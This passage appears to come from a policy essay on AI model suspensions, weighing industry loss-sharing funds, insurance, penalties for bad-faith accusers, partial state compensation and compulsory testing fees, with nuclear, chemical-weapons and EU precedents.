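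An industry fund spreads the loss among developers. With five equal developers, a false alarm costing €200 million would cost each of them €40 million, including any rival that had caused it with a dishonest report. American nuclear operators already share costs similarly. If the damage from an accident exceeds the reactor's insurance, every operator must help compensate the victims. This gives operators a reason to watch each other's safety, and AI developers might do the same. However, the nuclear scheme covers real accidents, and careful developers may object to paying for repeated false alarms caused by a competitor's poor records. The fund could charge that competitor more.

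Insurers could adjust premiums for risk even more finely. An insurer might demand tested safeguards before it covers a suspension, which would encourage care without any action by a regulator. Insurers so far have little to base a price on. One order can also affect every customer of a model on the same day, so the claims would arrive together. Ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage, and a government order to switch off software causes none. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from standard business policies. Insurance may eventually cover customers for a few weeks' disruption, but it is unlikely to cover a developer's main product soon.

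Making the accuser pay works only for a narrow class of reports, those made in bad faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand an inspection of another, and the Executive Council must consider whether a state that abuses this right should pay part of the inspection's cost. A sincere accuser that turns out to be wrong owes nothing. The EU's whistleblower directive similarly requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

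Extending such penalties to honest mistakes would be a bad idea. A 5% chance that the report was true was enough to make restricting Heron worthwhile, but an engineer who is 5% sure will keep quiet if they would have to pay for being wrong. Amazon's researchers did get past the safeguard, so the company's warning in June would not have been abusive even if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak. The researchers were not responsible for how the government responded.

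No single rule gives everyone the right incentives. The most promising combination is to leave the loss with the developer when the danger is real, have the state pay part of the loss when an alarm is proven false, and make accusers pay only if they deliberately lied. Some taxpayer money would then go to very rich companies, which is a good reason to cap the payments. But if the state paid nothing, officials could ignore the losses that a mistaken suspension causes.

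### Who pays for testing

Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but somebody has to pay for them before a report arrives. CAISI depends partly on help from developers. In June, Anthropic promised computing power for government testing. This is useful, but a developer can reduce such gifts if it dislikes the results.

A compulsory fee avoids that problem. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and the EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision. A fee of 0.05% of turnover would raise €10 million a year from Heron's developer, whose turnover is €20 billion. A single well-timed test of Heron was worth about €45 million.

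Developers should pay the fee whether or not anyone has accused them. If they paid only after a positive result, the testing agency would have a financial reason to find danger. If they paid after every accusation, a rival could raise a competitor's costs by filing weak reports. A routine fee doesn't guarantee a strict regulator, though. The NRC was already collecting fees from Davis-Besse's owner when it agreed to the delay.
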